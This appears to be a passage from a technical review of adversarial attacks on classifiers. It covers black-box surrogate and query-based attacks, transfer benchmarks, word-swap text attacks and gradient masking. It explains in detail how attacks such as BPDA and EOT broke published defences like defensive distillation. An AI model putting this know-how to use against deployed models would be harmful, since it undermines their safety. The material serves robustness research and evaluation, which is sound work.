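The true minimum, 1/9 or about 0.111, lies in the last range. With a deep network, only the upper end of the range is certain, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget succeeds at every larger one. This holds for a perfect attack, since a larger ball contains the smaller one, but a real attack can fail at the larger budget if its steps grow with ε.

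Searching over six budgets with 100 passes each takes 600 passes per image. DDN and FMN do the same search with only one pass per budget, starting each pass from the previous perturbation. Pintor and colleagues therefore describe FMN as projected gradient descent with a changing constraint.

The distances from a minimum-norm attack give the robust accuracy at any budget without a further attack. If the distances for four images are 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30, the robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.03, 50% at 0.1 and 25% at 0.2. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at a budget as the share of images whose distance is no larger than the budget, so the median distance is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

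Both kinds of attack therefore concern the same curve, the lowest possible margin loss at each perturbation size ε. In the linear example under l2, the curve is 2 − 5ε. A fixed-budget attack searches for the curve's height at a chosen ε, and a minimum-norm attack searches for the ε where the curve crosses zero, here 0.4. A penalty weight selects a point on the curve indirectly, but if the curve is non-convex, some points may not correspond to any weight.

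A fixed-budget attack can use its passes to keep increasing the model's confidence in the wrong label, while a minimum-norm attack uses them to shrink the perturbation. The minimum-norm attack therefore ends close to the decision boundary, and its adversarial example can fail on a slightly different model.

An attack built for one purpose can still do well at the other. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with projected gradient descent at fixed budgets on two undefended ImageNet models, with 1,000 queries for each attack:

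| Budget | ResNet-18, PGD / FMN | VGG-16, PGD / FMN |
|---|---|---|
| l1, 1.0 | 31.4% / 38.4% | 30.4% / 39.8% |
| l2, 0.15 | 61.7% / 65.8% | 61.4% / 66.2% |
| l∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% / 55.2% | 49.0% / 49.0% |

FMN matched or exceeded the fixed-budget attack in every case, but the l∞ comparison may have been unfair. The smallest step size Pintor and colleagues tried for projected gradient descent was 0.001, more than twice the budget. If the attack used the usual sign steps, each step moved every pixel with a nonzero derivative to one edge of its permitted range, or to 0 or 1 if the pixel reached that limit first, so the attack could not make finer adjustments.

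## What happens when gradients are unavailable or inputs are discrete?

The attacks described so far compute exact derivatives of a model and can change the input by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker who can only send queries does not have these derivatives, and one who edits text cannot make arbitrarily small changes, because there is no continuous range of words between "good" and "bad". The two-step loop still works in both situations, but the attacker has to estimate sensitivity differently when gradients are unavailable and select perturbations differently when inputs are discrete.

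### Training a surrogate from labels

In a 2016 paper on black-box attacks, Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The attacker collects a few images, queries the model for their labels and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then uses the surrogate's Jacobian to choose a direction in which to shift each image, queries the model for the new labels, adds the shifted images to the training set and trains again. Each round doubles the training set, so 100 starting images require 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 labels after six rounds. Surrogates failed to learn when the queries used random noise instead of shifted images.

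With n starting images and ρ rounds, shifting only a random sample of κ images per round after the first σ rounds reduces the number of queries from n · 2^ρ to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). For n = 100, ρ = 6, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the total falls from 6,400 to 2,000.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them without revealing its architecture. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3:

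| Starting images | Accuracy of the surrogate | Error rate of MetaMind's model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from the MNIST test set | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

A surrogate can be useful to an attacker even if it classifies poorly. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

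The surrogate's architecture appears to affect the attack's success, although Papernot and colleagues concluded that it has little effect. In their experiments at ε = 0.4, the error rate of the attacked model ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine surrogate architectures, and the best surrogate had the same architecture as the attacked model. The perturbation budgets were also large. In another of their experiments, the error rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. As ε grew, MetaMind's model labelled most images 4 or 8 regardless of the digit shown, so these results provide little evidence about whether the attack can produce a chosen label.

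### What makes an attack transfer?

Demontis and colleagues analysed transfer with the linear approximation of the loss. Let g be the input gradient of the attacked model and ĝ that of the surrogate. An attacker with an l2 budget moves along ĝ, which raises the attacked model's loss by about

ε (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The increase is largest when the surrogate is the attacked model itself. With g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, three surrogates give these increases:

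| Surrogate gradient | cos θ | Increase, l2 step | Increase, sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

A sign step loses nothing as long as the signs agree, but it can lower the loss if one important sign is wrong.

Demontis and colleagues link transfer to two quantities in the formula, the size of the attacked model's input gradient, ‖g‖, and the alignment between the gradients, cos θ. They also link it to the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as the variance of the loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on other samples of the same data. If this variance is high, the attack may move toward a loss maximum that exists only in one trained copy of the surrogate.

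To test these ideas, they trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the attacked models and the surrogates, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each learning method, they compared a strongly regularised version, which fits a smoother function, with a weakly regularised one. The smoother version always had smaller input gradients and was harder to attack with full access. It was also the better surrogate, even when trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. Attacks transferred better from surrogates with less variable losses. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio between the error rates under surrogate-based and full-access attacks.

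Gradient size indicates vulnerability only among models trained with the same learning method. A logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable. Alignment is also of limited use to a real attacker, who cannot measure it without the attacked model's gradient. The largest neural network in the digit experiment had two hidden layers of 50 units, so the evidence comes from much simpler models than those in later work on transfer.

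### Transfer attacks under equal conditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer. They sorted them into six groups, each of which alters a different part of the loop:

| Group | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | how the attack combines gradients from several passes or nearby points | momentum |
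| Input transformation | the image on which the attack computes the gradient | random resizing and padding |
| Advanced objective | the loss | difference between internal features |
| Model-related | the surrogate's training, forward pass or backward pass | more gradient through skip connections |
| Ensemble | the number of surrogates | average over four networks |
| Generation | the loop itself | a trained network that outputs the perturbation |

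They then ran the attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an l∞ budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks used ten passes and targeted attacks used 300. In most experiments the surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the other models were three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The table shows untargeted success rates. Wang and colleagues include the surrogate in their averages, which inflates the scores of attacks that overfit to it, so the last column gives the average recalculated without the surrogate.

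| Attack | Surrogate | ViT (a transformer) | Adversarially trained model | Average of the 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 49.2% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| Iterative sign method | 99.6% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 99.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7% | 13.2% | 40.5% | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 100.0% | 15.1% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
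| MEF | 99.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

Iterating the sign step doubled its success on the surrogate but reduced it on the other models, because the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that the other models do not share. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, and MEF searches for a region where the loss stays high around the image. OPS, an input-transformation attack, applies random transformations and perturbations when calculating the gradient. The success of these methods fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother loss surfaces help transfer, although the benchmark did not test that explanation.

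When attacks are tested under equal settings, their ranking also differs from the one in the literature. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM appeared after VMI-FGSM but are far weaker, and AI-FGTM does not beat ordinary momentum. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in other groups of attacks and attribute it to papers that left strong earlier attacks out of their comparisons. For example, some papers on input transformations compared their attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

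How the attacks compare also depends on which models they are tested against. TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate shifted copies of the image, was weaker than random resizing on all seven undefended models other than the surrogate. But it fooled DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a generative model, in 32.3% of cases, compared with 19.9% for random resizing. The figures for the adversarially trained model should also be interpreted with care. Five of the eight attacks in the table have rates between 39.7% and 40.6% on it, probably because it already misclassifies many unaltered images.

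The benchmark gives each attack the same number of passes, but VMI-FGSM and many of its successors compute several gradients per pass, so part of their advantage may come from the extra computation. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this computation, and to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since rounding to whole brightness levels can weaken an attack.

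Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, reached the target for 41.5% of images on ViT and 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. L2T had a higher rate than Everywhere on every undefended model in the table, although the paper's text describes Everywhere as the best attack in this group. OPS reached the target for 45.2% of images on the adversarially trained model, even though the text describes all the attacks as ineffective against defences.

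### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient of the attacked model directly and needs no surrogate. The simplest estimate changes one component at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, calculated from the scores, h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 in component i and 0 elsewhere. Estimating one gradient takes 2d queries for an input with d components, which is 8 for the four-pixel toy image and 536,406 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels. An iterative attack needs a new gradient on every pass. Chen and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of queries is enough to stop such an attack.

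They therefore change all components at once, in b random directions u of length 1, and average the results:

q = (d / 2hb) Σ (f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) u

The difference of the two scores, divided by 2h, measures the slope along u. If the true gradient is (3, 4), the slope along (0.8, 0.6) is 4.8, which contributes 2 × 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (7.68, 5.76). The slope along (−0.6, 0.8) is 1.4, which contributes (−1.68, 2.24). The average is exactly (3, 4) because the two directions are perpendicular and span the whole space. With far fewer directions than components, the estimate is noisy but still points toward higher scores on average. Chen and colleagues use this estimate in the same Frank–Wolfe update as in their full-access attack and smooth out the noise with momentum. Their convergence proof still requires a number of queries proportional to d.

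Natural evolution strategies use almost the same formula, averaging f(x + σξ)ξ over random vectors ξ drawn from a normal distribution. To first order, this average approaches σ∇f(x), because the constant term f(x)ξ averages to zero. But in a finite sample, the constant term can dominate. If the loss is 2, the gradient has length 5 and σ is 0.001, a typical random change alters the loss by about 0.005, so the loss itself is 400 times as large as the change. Querying x + σξ and x − σξ in pairs cancels the constant term.

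*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* proves that one variant of consensus-based optimization approximates the gradient with errors comparable to those of evolution strategies. In the experiments, the two performed about equally well. The original consensus-based method beat both in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but was the worst of the methods tested in targeted attacks on ImageNet.

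### Searching over directions when only the label is visible

If the model returns only a label, these differences are almost always zero. The distance to the decision boundary is more informative. For a direction v, let r(v) be the smallest r at which x + rv gets a different label. A binary search can measure r(v) from labels alone, and r(v) usually changes gradually as v turns, so the attacker can minimise r(v) over directions.

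One such attack, Sign-OPT, tries about 200 small random changes to the direction v, records whether each one shortens or lengthens the distance to the boundary, and combines the results into an estimated gradient of r(v). RayS does not estimate a gradient. It considers only directions in which every component is 1 or −1, because strong l∞ perturbations tend to lie at the corners of the permitted box. It starts with all ones, reverses the signs in one block of components at a time, keeps each reversal that shortens the distance to the boundary, and then moves to smaller blocks.

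On the four-pixel toy image, brightening every pixel as far as the box allows reaches label 4 at r = 0.2. Reversing the direction for the first two pixels gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), which reaches label 4 at r = 0.111. Any further reversal increases the distance, so the search has found the minimum l∞ perturbation. This perturbation has the same direction as the sign step, so the attacker has found that direction without computing a derivative.

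Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that this holds more generally and that sign-reversing attacks approximate the sign of the gradient. They also show why random guessing would be too slow. For a CIFAR-10 image, with the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, an attacker would need about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses for a 50% chance of finding a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient. (The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200.) The bound is loose, but a normal approximation still gives tens of millions of guesses.

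Blocks help because neighbouring pixels often have derivatives of the same sign. If a block contains both signs, the effects of reversing it partly cancel, and the search makes little progress until the blocks get smaller. Liu and colleagues therefore choose a starting pattern from the image's frequency content, which requires no queries, and try to keep the regions of that pattern intact during the search.

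A chosen label is harder to reach because most directions from the original image never enter that label's region. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the signs of the difference between the original image and a randomly chosen image from a class other than the target as the search direction. This reached the target label in 21.48% of cases on CIFAR-10 but only 0.52% on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes. When the other image came from the target class, the rates rose to 38.66% and 10.12%.

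GuidedRay therefore rotates, crops or recolours an image of the target class, or adds noise to it, and spends one query on each resulting direction until one reaches the target. It then shortens the perturbation with the RayS search. The table gives targeted success rates after 5,000 queries on undefended models:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
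| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| HSJA | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

RayS is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was designed for untargeted attacks and received no image of the target class. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4% when it received 30 such images instead of one. The ImageNet perturbation budget is large, at 51 brightness levels out of 255. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded in 5.7% of cases, and no competing attack exceeded 1.3%.

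### Swapping words

A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker with full access can differentiate the loss with respect to these numbers, but moving an embedding a short way along the gradient usually gives a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to replace one word with another, however far that moves the embedding.

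*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to rank the possible swaps. If g is the gradient at one position, replacing the item a by b changes the loss by approximately

g·(e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the vectors that represent the two items. The original attack mainly swaps characters, but the formula applies equally to words. For a text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 600,000 single swaps. Testing them all would take 600,000 forward passes, while one backward pass supplies the gradients needed to score every swap. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best partly changed texts at each step instead of only one.

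The estimate is accurate for short moves, and a swap can be a long one. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive as long as the margin m = e₁ + e₂² is above zero, where (e₁, e₂) is the embedding of one word in the review. The word is "good", with embedding (1, 0.5), so the margin is 1.25 and its gradient is (1, 1). These invented candidates could replace it:

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change of the margin | True change | New margin |
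|---|---|---|---|---|
| grand | (0.8, −1.5) | −2.2 | +1.8 | 3.05 |
| slow | (−0.5, 0.4) | −1.6 | −1.59 | −0.34 |
| okay | (0, 0.2) | −1.3 | −1.21 | 0.04 |

The estimate ranks "grand" first, although this swap makes the classifier more confident in the original label. The estimate's error is the square of the move in the second component, which is 4 for "grand" and 0.01 for "slow". An image attack would take shorter steps to reduce the error from this curvature, but a word swap cannot be made smaller. The attacker can instead use the estimate to shortlist candidates and run each one through the model. Three forward passes are enough to find that "slow" changes the label.

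"Slow" also changes what the review means, so a reader might agree with the new label. A budget in embedding space does not prevent such changes in meaning, because words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

### Four components of a text attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library, builds each attack on a text classifier from four components. The goal function determines whether the output counts as a success and scores partial progress. The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The constraints reject proposals that break the grammar or drift too far from the original meaning, so they serve as the budget. The search method selects which remaining proposals to try and keep. The gradient from the original loop can help generate or rank proposals, but many text attacks use only the model's scores.

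Early text attacks rank words by importance and replace them greedily. According to Wang and colleagues, these attacks often get stuck in local optima. Later attacks use genetic algorithms or particle swarms, which improve many altered texts in parallel, and some take replacements from a language model that considers the surrounding words.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared such search methods while holding the transformation and constraints fixed. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search method and loosened the limits on permitted changes at the same time, so either could have raised the success rate. The paper recommends greedy search in order of word importance when texts are long or time is limited, and beam search or particle swarms otherwise.

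Longer texts take more queries to attack. Suppose a text has 20 words with ten candidate replacements each. Ranking the words by removing each in turn takes 20 queries, and trying the candidates in that order takes at most 200 more. A greedy search that compares every possible swap before each choice needs 200 queries for the first word and 190 for the second, for a total of 900 if it changes five words. A beam search repeats these comparisons for each text it keeps.

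### Features that can only be added

Malware detection restricts the permitted changes further, because the program must keep working. Demontis and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is represented by a list of ones and zeros that show which features it has, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. The attacker may only change zeros to ones, since removing a feature could disable the malicious function. The l1 budget therefore limits the number of added features, and the experiments allowed up to 30.

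Suppose a linear detector flags an app when its score is above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.0. Removing a permission with weight 2.0 would lower the score the most, but the malware needs it to work. Adding two harmless features with weights −0.8 and −0.5 brings the score to −0.3, so the detector no longer flags the app. Unlike in the word example, the first-order estimate is exact, because the detector is linear.

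The main findings from the handwritten digits held for malware, but random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were much more robust on malware. On the digits, an l2 attack on a surrogate changed nearly every pixel, and even a tiny change can send an image down a different branch of a tree. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that adds only a few features to an app is unlikely to affect all the trees.

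## Why do these attacks fail on some models?

Even an attacker with full access to a model can fail to find adversarial examples that exist near an image, because the model's gradients may give no usable direction. This happened with defensive distillation, the defence for which Papernot and colleagues wrote the two-step framework.

### How distillation hid the gradients

Defensive distillation changes only the training. It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while a temperature of 100 gives 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and uses its output probabilities to relabel the training images. A second network of the same design is trained on those labels at the same temperature, and it classifies new images at a temperature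 of 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected defensive distillation to make the model smoother, so that a small change in a pixel would have less effect on the output. For fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian. But to give confident answers at a temperature of 100, the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large, and these logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average l1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a distilled one.

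With logits this large, the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class. If the four-pixel toy classifier had logits of 200, 100 and 0, the probability of label 4 would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the input gradient would be more than 10⁴⁰ times smaller than before. On CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues saw derivatives shrink by factors of more than 10³⁰. At T = 100, the mean derivative size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

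They then ran the Jacobian saliency map attack on 100 images per dataset, with all nine wrong labels as targets and at most 112 changed components:

| Temperature | Success, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.37 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt. They also estimated that distillation increased the smallest successful perturbation on MNIST from 1.55% of the pixels to about 14%. However, they measured this with the same attack, which was limited to 112 pixels, or 14.3%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient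 sign method.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, restored the missing division. Their attack divides the logits by T before the softmax, so the derivatives no longer vanish. It also scores single pixels instead of pairs, and subtracts the effect on the other classes instead of multiplying by it. On MNIST at T = 100, it reached the target in 96.4% of cases and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The attack was adapted to distilled networks, and on an ordinary network it succeeded in 86% of cases.

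A month later, they avoided the softmax altogether by differentiating a margin loss, which they calculated from the logits. These attacks reached every target on the distilled networks. The table gives the average perturbation size for random targets:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary / distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary / distilled |
|---|---|---|
| l0 (pixels) | 16 / 19 | 13 / 15 |
| l2 | 1.76 / 2.2 | 0.33 / 0.60 |
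| l∞ | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.013 / 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. With distillation, the CIFAR-10 perturbations grew by about 80% in l2 and l∞ but stayed small. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had practically no correlation with the l2 distance (−0.05).

The logit version of the saliency attack also fails on distilled networks, so using logits is not enough by itself. Its score counts all competing classes equally, so the attack can reject a useful pixel because of its effect on a class that has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits also make these irrelevant effects larger. The margin loss avoids this problem by including only the strongest competing class. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing after they divided the logits by T.

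They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the target class to outscore every other class by a large margin. With a margin of 40, nearly all of the examples also fooled the distilled network. This showed that the distilled network still had adversarial inputs and that only the sensitivity estimate had failed.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

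Researchers call this effect gradient masking: the model has no gradients that are useful for an attack, but it still has adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which the design of a defence makes masking unavoidable. They list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
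- A query-only attack does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each sign is a result that should be impossible if the gradient attack works properly. For instance, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

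Pintor and colleagues turned such advice into six automatic checks, each tied to a part of their general algorithm:

| Failure | Part of the loop | The check raises an alarm if | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradients | sensitivity estimation | the input gradient is zero or its calculation gives an error | differentiable stand-in |
| Random gradients | sensitivity estimation | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | averaging |
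| Last point returned | choice of the result | the returned point fails but an earlier one succeeded | keep the best point |
| Stopping too early | number and length of steps | the last ten passes supplied 1% or more of the total progress | more passes or longer steps |
| Defence left out | choice of surrogate | the attack fools the surrogate but not the real model | attack every component |
| Stuck search | loss | an attack without a budget fails | different loss |

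The evaluator runs the two gradient checks before the attack, on only ten images, because a single alarm would make a full run pointless. The next three checks use the record of the attack. If the attack still fails and no check has raised an alarm, the evaluator tries an unlimited attack on ten images.

### Unusable gradients and BPDA

Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operation in the forward pass but replaces it with a differentiable approximation when calculating the gradient. If the operation g changes the image very little, the identity function can serve as the approximation. The gradient of f(g(x)) is then approximately the gradient of f at the point g(x).

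Suppose a defender rounds every pixel of the toy image (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The true gradient is zero because rounding removes any tiny change. BPDA instead gives the classifier's usual gradient, with signs (−1, −1, 1, 1). After two untargeted sign steps of 0.05, rounding restores the original image. The third step gives (0.85, 0.35, 0.65, 0.15), which rounds to (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25), and the classifier outputs 4. The rounding raised the smallest successful l∞ perturbation only from 0.111 to about 0.125.

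BPDA only approximates the gradient, so attacks that use it often need more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that the real operation must stay in the forward pass. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made some attacks much weaker and others ineffective.

For distillation, Pintor and colleagues obtained a usable gradient by switching to the logits. Their check detects only zeros and errors, so it would miss a gradient that is wrong but not zero.

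### Random gradients and averaging

Other defences resize the image at random or switch off random units, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average output over the random choices t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side from several random draws on each pass. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, so its average is 1. A single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time, but the average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

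To detect unstable losses, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss at the image, L₀, with the losses Lᵢ at 100 nearby points. They average |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀| and cap the result at 1. For example, if the loss is 2.0 at the image and 1.4, 2.6 and 2.2 at three neighbours, the average is 0.23, which is above the threshold of 0.1. The value was about 0.02 or less on models without masking, and 0.41 and 1 on two models with unstable losses.

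The paper's text and pseudocode differ on how to draw the neighbours. The text describes a ball with a radius of 0.001, but the pseudocode draws from a box, where a typical neighbour of a CIFAR-10 image is 16 times that distance away. Anyone who reuses the threshold should check which version the code follows.

Averaging can also help against a model with no randomness. One defence that Pintor and colleagues tested, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer, so the loss jumps from one point to the next. They smoothed the loss by averaging over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image.

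BPDA and EOT had already overturned many published results in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine learning conference:

| Defence | Repair | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
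| Image quilting and similar transformations (ImageNet) | both | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The defenders had adversarially trained a model with this encoding against a weak attack, so under the repaired attack it did worse than adversarial training without the encoding, which kept about 50% accuracy. The defense's first evaluation already contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the full-access attack left it at 80%.

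The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not lower the claimed robustness of the other two, which used adversarial training. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its designers had not intended as a defence.

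### Failures after the gradient is correct

Even with a good gradient, an attack can give the wrong result if its code returns only the last point and misses an earlier success, as in the three-class example. Pintor and colleagues fixed this with a wrapper that stores the best point found so far. Their check for this problem flagged 23% of the images in the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all.

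One way to check for attacks that stop too early is to record the best loss so far after each pass. If this loss fell from 3.0 to 1.0 over the whole run and from 1.1 to 1.0 in the last ten passes, those passes supplied 5% of the progress, so the attack needs to run longer. The designers of one defence, an ensemble of deliberately different networks, had tested it with only ten passes. In a run that short, the last ten passes supply all of the progress, so the check flags the attack if the loss improves at all. With 100 passes, the ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. Even when the check flags nothing, the attack may not have found the best point, because fixed-step attacks often level off at a worse loss than Auto-PGD reaches.

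Another mistake is to leave the defence out of the attack. The designers of a JPEG-based defence could not differentiate the compression, so they attacked the network without it. They used DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, and the compression often undid such a small change. Pintor and colleagues added a stand-in for the compression to the attack and used projected gradient descent to make the model confidently wrong. They consider this kind of repair hard to automate because it depends on how the defence works.

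In the last type of failure, the search gets stuck far from any adversarial example. Deep neural rejection, for instance, adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, and an attack can end up there, with the image rejected instead of misclassified. The remedy was a loss that steers the attack away from the rejection class.

### Seven defences before and after the repairs

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then repaired the attacks. They also ran Auto-PGD with two losses to see whether an automatic attack would have found the same errors. The table gives robust accuracy:

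| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
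| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The repaired attack was the strongest, or within one percentage point of the strongest, in every row. Neither version of Auto-PGD was reliable on all seven defences. The logit ratio solved the problem caused by distillation but did badly on deep neural rejection, whose scores are often nearly equal, which makes the ratio's denominator tiny. None of the six checks flagged a problem in two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network (0%) and one of an adversarially trained network (48%).

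The distillation result depends on a budget that the paper gives as 0.5 in the main text but 0.3 in the appendix. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey image, so no classifier could keep a high robust accuracy.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a model may not be robust even if none of the checks detects a problem, since a stronger attack may still succeed. They compare the checks to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

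An alarm can also be hard to interpret. On six more recent defences, unlimited Auto-PGD failed on at least two of ten images. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable but did not report a repaired attack that lowered the robust accuracies. An unlimited attack also searches far from the original image, so it may get stuck in places that an attack with a budget of 8/255 never reaches.

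### Failures reported in 2025 and 2026

Gradient masking can appear in models that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks that became so confident after ordinary training that rounding reduced their gradients to zero, as happens in distilled networks. The remedy was again a loss based on logits, in this case a modified logit ratio, because the usual ratio needs at least three classes and these networks have only two.

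TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight do this and make the model look more robust than it is, according to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher.

Talluri also describes work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classification. Earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the many cleaning steps incorrectly and used too few random draws. Correcting both errors made the robustness collapse, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A check for zero gradients might not have found the gradient error.

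Researchers now often test their own defences for masking, but the tests vary in strength. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks its defence for the five warning signs and finds none. For example, iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and accuracy falls to 0% at some larger budgets. These results rule out a complete failure of the gradient, but a partly masked model could pass the same tests.

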